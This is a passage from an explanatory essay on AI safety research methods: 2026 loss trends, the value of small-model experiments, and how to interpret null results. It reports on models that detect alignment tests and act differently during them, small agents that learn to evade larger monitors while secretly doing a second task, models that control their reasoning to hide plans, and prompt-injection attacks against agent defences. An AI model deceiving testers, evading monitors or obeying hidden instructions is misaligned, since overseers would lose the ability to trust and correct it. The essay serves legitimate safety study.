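None of these trends reversed within the sizes tested, unlike those on the 2022 contest tasks. But a researcher who had measured incoherence only on easy questions would have predicted the wrong direction for hard ones, which are closer to the work people will want future systems to do.

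### The loss trend that changed in 2026

Even loss can depart from its past trend. Using OpenAI's figures for 13 models, Cotra and Denain found that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76, the level at which models solved open mathematical problems, would take nearly seven years at the old rate and just under one at the new rate.

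This doesn't refute the power law, because METR's graph relates loss to release date, while the power law relates loss to model size when the training method stays the same. A trend over time also depends on how much computation companies buy, when they use it and what their researchers invent, and any of these can change suddenly.

In *gw's Shortform* on LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that this is what happened. By this account, OpenAI failed for two years to scale up its pretraining, then succeeded with a model known as Spud in about March 2026. The company's president described Spud as two years of research bearing fruit at once. If gw is right, part of the acceleration was catching up, and projecting the new rate several years ahead would be as risky as projecting the old one was.

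The measurement is also open to doubt. OpenAI's set of test text is small, and Don't Worry About the Vase mentions a concern that the figures may not account for a change in how the models split text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the curve's shape could be an artefact, though the blog calls this unlikely. The Swedish news site Techkoll (2026) reports that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranges from about four to ten times, depending on how the researchers fit the trend. Anthropic's loss, measured on different text, also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though the change is less clear.

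More surprisingly, scores on general measures of ability didn't start rising faster at the same time. Techkoll reports no change of pace in early 2026 on either of two indexes that combine many tests, one from METR and one from the research group Epoch AI. Progress had sped up earlier. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on its index has risen 90% faster since April 2024 than before. Time horizons began rising 40% faster that October. Yet OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 almost three years later.

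The main explanation for the earlier gains is reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining and so doesn't affect a base model's loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3, which had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. It is less clear why the index didn't jump when loss did. Researchers at METR suggest a possible explanation, which is that models also differ in how well they use long stretches of reasoning, so gains in one factor can hide a change in the other.

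Some tests also did not show the earlier acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* compares four measures, and progress on one of them, a set of unusual programming tasks, followed a single straight line throughout. Those tasks allow only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers may not have trained their models for such conditions.

A forecaster who relied on the loss values of OpenAI's models would have missed most of the progress between 2023 and 2025, and one who relied on the indexes in 2026 would have missed a large change in pretraining. The claim that models of equal loss behave alike is therefore of limited use to safety researchers. It may help them pick a small stand-in for a larger base model, but the future system they are worried about will probably also have had a great deal of reinforcement learning.

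### What small models are good for

The main argument for experimenting on small models is that they need little enough computation for researchers to do the experiments properly. The computation used in one training run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations would be enough for a million runs of 10<sup>19</sup>. Researchers can repeat an experiment with different random seeds, change one thing at a time, and find out whether a result was luck. They can also inspect and alter the model's weights, which the developers of the strongest models rarely allow. Even when a model is open, a large size makes experiments harder, as Dombrowski and colleagues found with the largest Llama.

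The main objection is that some failures require abilities that small models lack. To behave well only during tests, a model must be able to tell when it is being tested. In *Measuring alignment eval tells*, Girit, Hariharan and Shor (2026) used AI agents to explore 19 tests of alignment, which examine how a model chooses to behave, and 36 tests of ability. The researchers found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looks fake or a task looks like a trap. An experiment on an older or smaller model could therefore miss a kind of deception that has only recently become possible.

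This objection applies to some failures more than others. In *Early Results on Monitorability in QA Settings*, Cheng, Kwa and Parikh (2025) studied AI agents that secretly work on a second task while a monitoring model reads what they write. They found that small models can learn to evade larger monitors, so at least this failure can occur without a very strong model. Small models are most useful for failures like this, which researchers can produce, study and try to prevent with few resources.

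### When a weak model doesn't fail

Suppose researchers run a test 300 times on a weak model and it never fails. If its true failure rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be

(1 − *p*)<sup>300</sup>

which falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. So they can be fairly confident that this model fails less than 1% of the time under these conditions. They can also reject the claim that the training method always produces the failure. Neither conclusion says much about a stronger model.

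The reason becomes clear if we split the failure into two parts:

*P*(failure) = *P*(able) × *P*(fails, if able)

Suppose a weak model recognises 1% of tests and hides a bad habit in 40% of those. It then deceives the testers in 0.4% of all tests, so there is about a 30% chance that 300 tests will show no deception even though the model is inclined to deceive. A stronger model with the same inclination might recognise 90% of tests, and it would then deceive the testers in 36% of them.

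In Xu and colleagues' experiments with a defence called DRIFT, no attacks succeeded against four of the 15 models, but those four completed fewer than 10% of users' ordinary tasks while under attack. This is no evidence that DRIFT works, because the models did too little of anything to do what the attacker wanted.

Researchers can make a null result more informative by first checking that the model is capable of the failure being tested for. In the DRIFT case, they can check how many ordinary tasks it completes. For deception during tests, they could tell the weak model that it is in a test and see whether its behaviour changes. This makes up for the model's inability to recognise the test and measures the second part of the formula directly. It is an imperfect substitute, because a model may react differently to being told it is in a test than to working that out itself.

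The check should include some effort at elicitation. METR's *Fine-tuning experiments on CoT controllability* (2026) measured how well four reasoning models could follow instructions about what to write in their step-by-step reasoning. A model that can do this could hide its plans from people who read its reasoning. The models succeeded 2.9% of the time on average before fine-tuning. A small amount of fine-tuning on other examples raised this to 8.8%, so a test without it would have underestimated the ability by a factor of three.

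Seeing a failure in a weak model is better evidence than not seeing it, because it shows that the failure doesn't require much ability. The failure may still disappear in stronger models, as most of the unrunnable programs did in the larger Gemma-4 models.

A null result can extend to stronger models if its cause doesn't depend on the model's strength. Xu and colleagues' own defence, CapLite, stopped all 13,935 attacks across the 15 models. It fixes the list of actions that could change anything, such as payments or messages, before the agent reads any outside text. Ordinary code then blocks any payment or message to a recipient the user didn't name. Even a more capable model that was far easier to deceive couldn't get such a payment past the code. But the model still writes the body of each message, which the code doesn't check, so a hidden instruction can influence that text.
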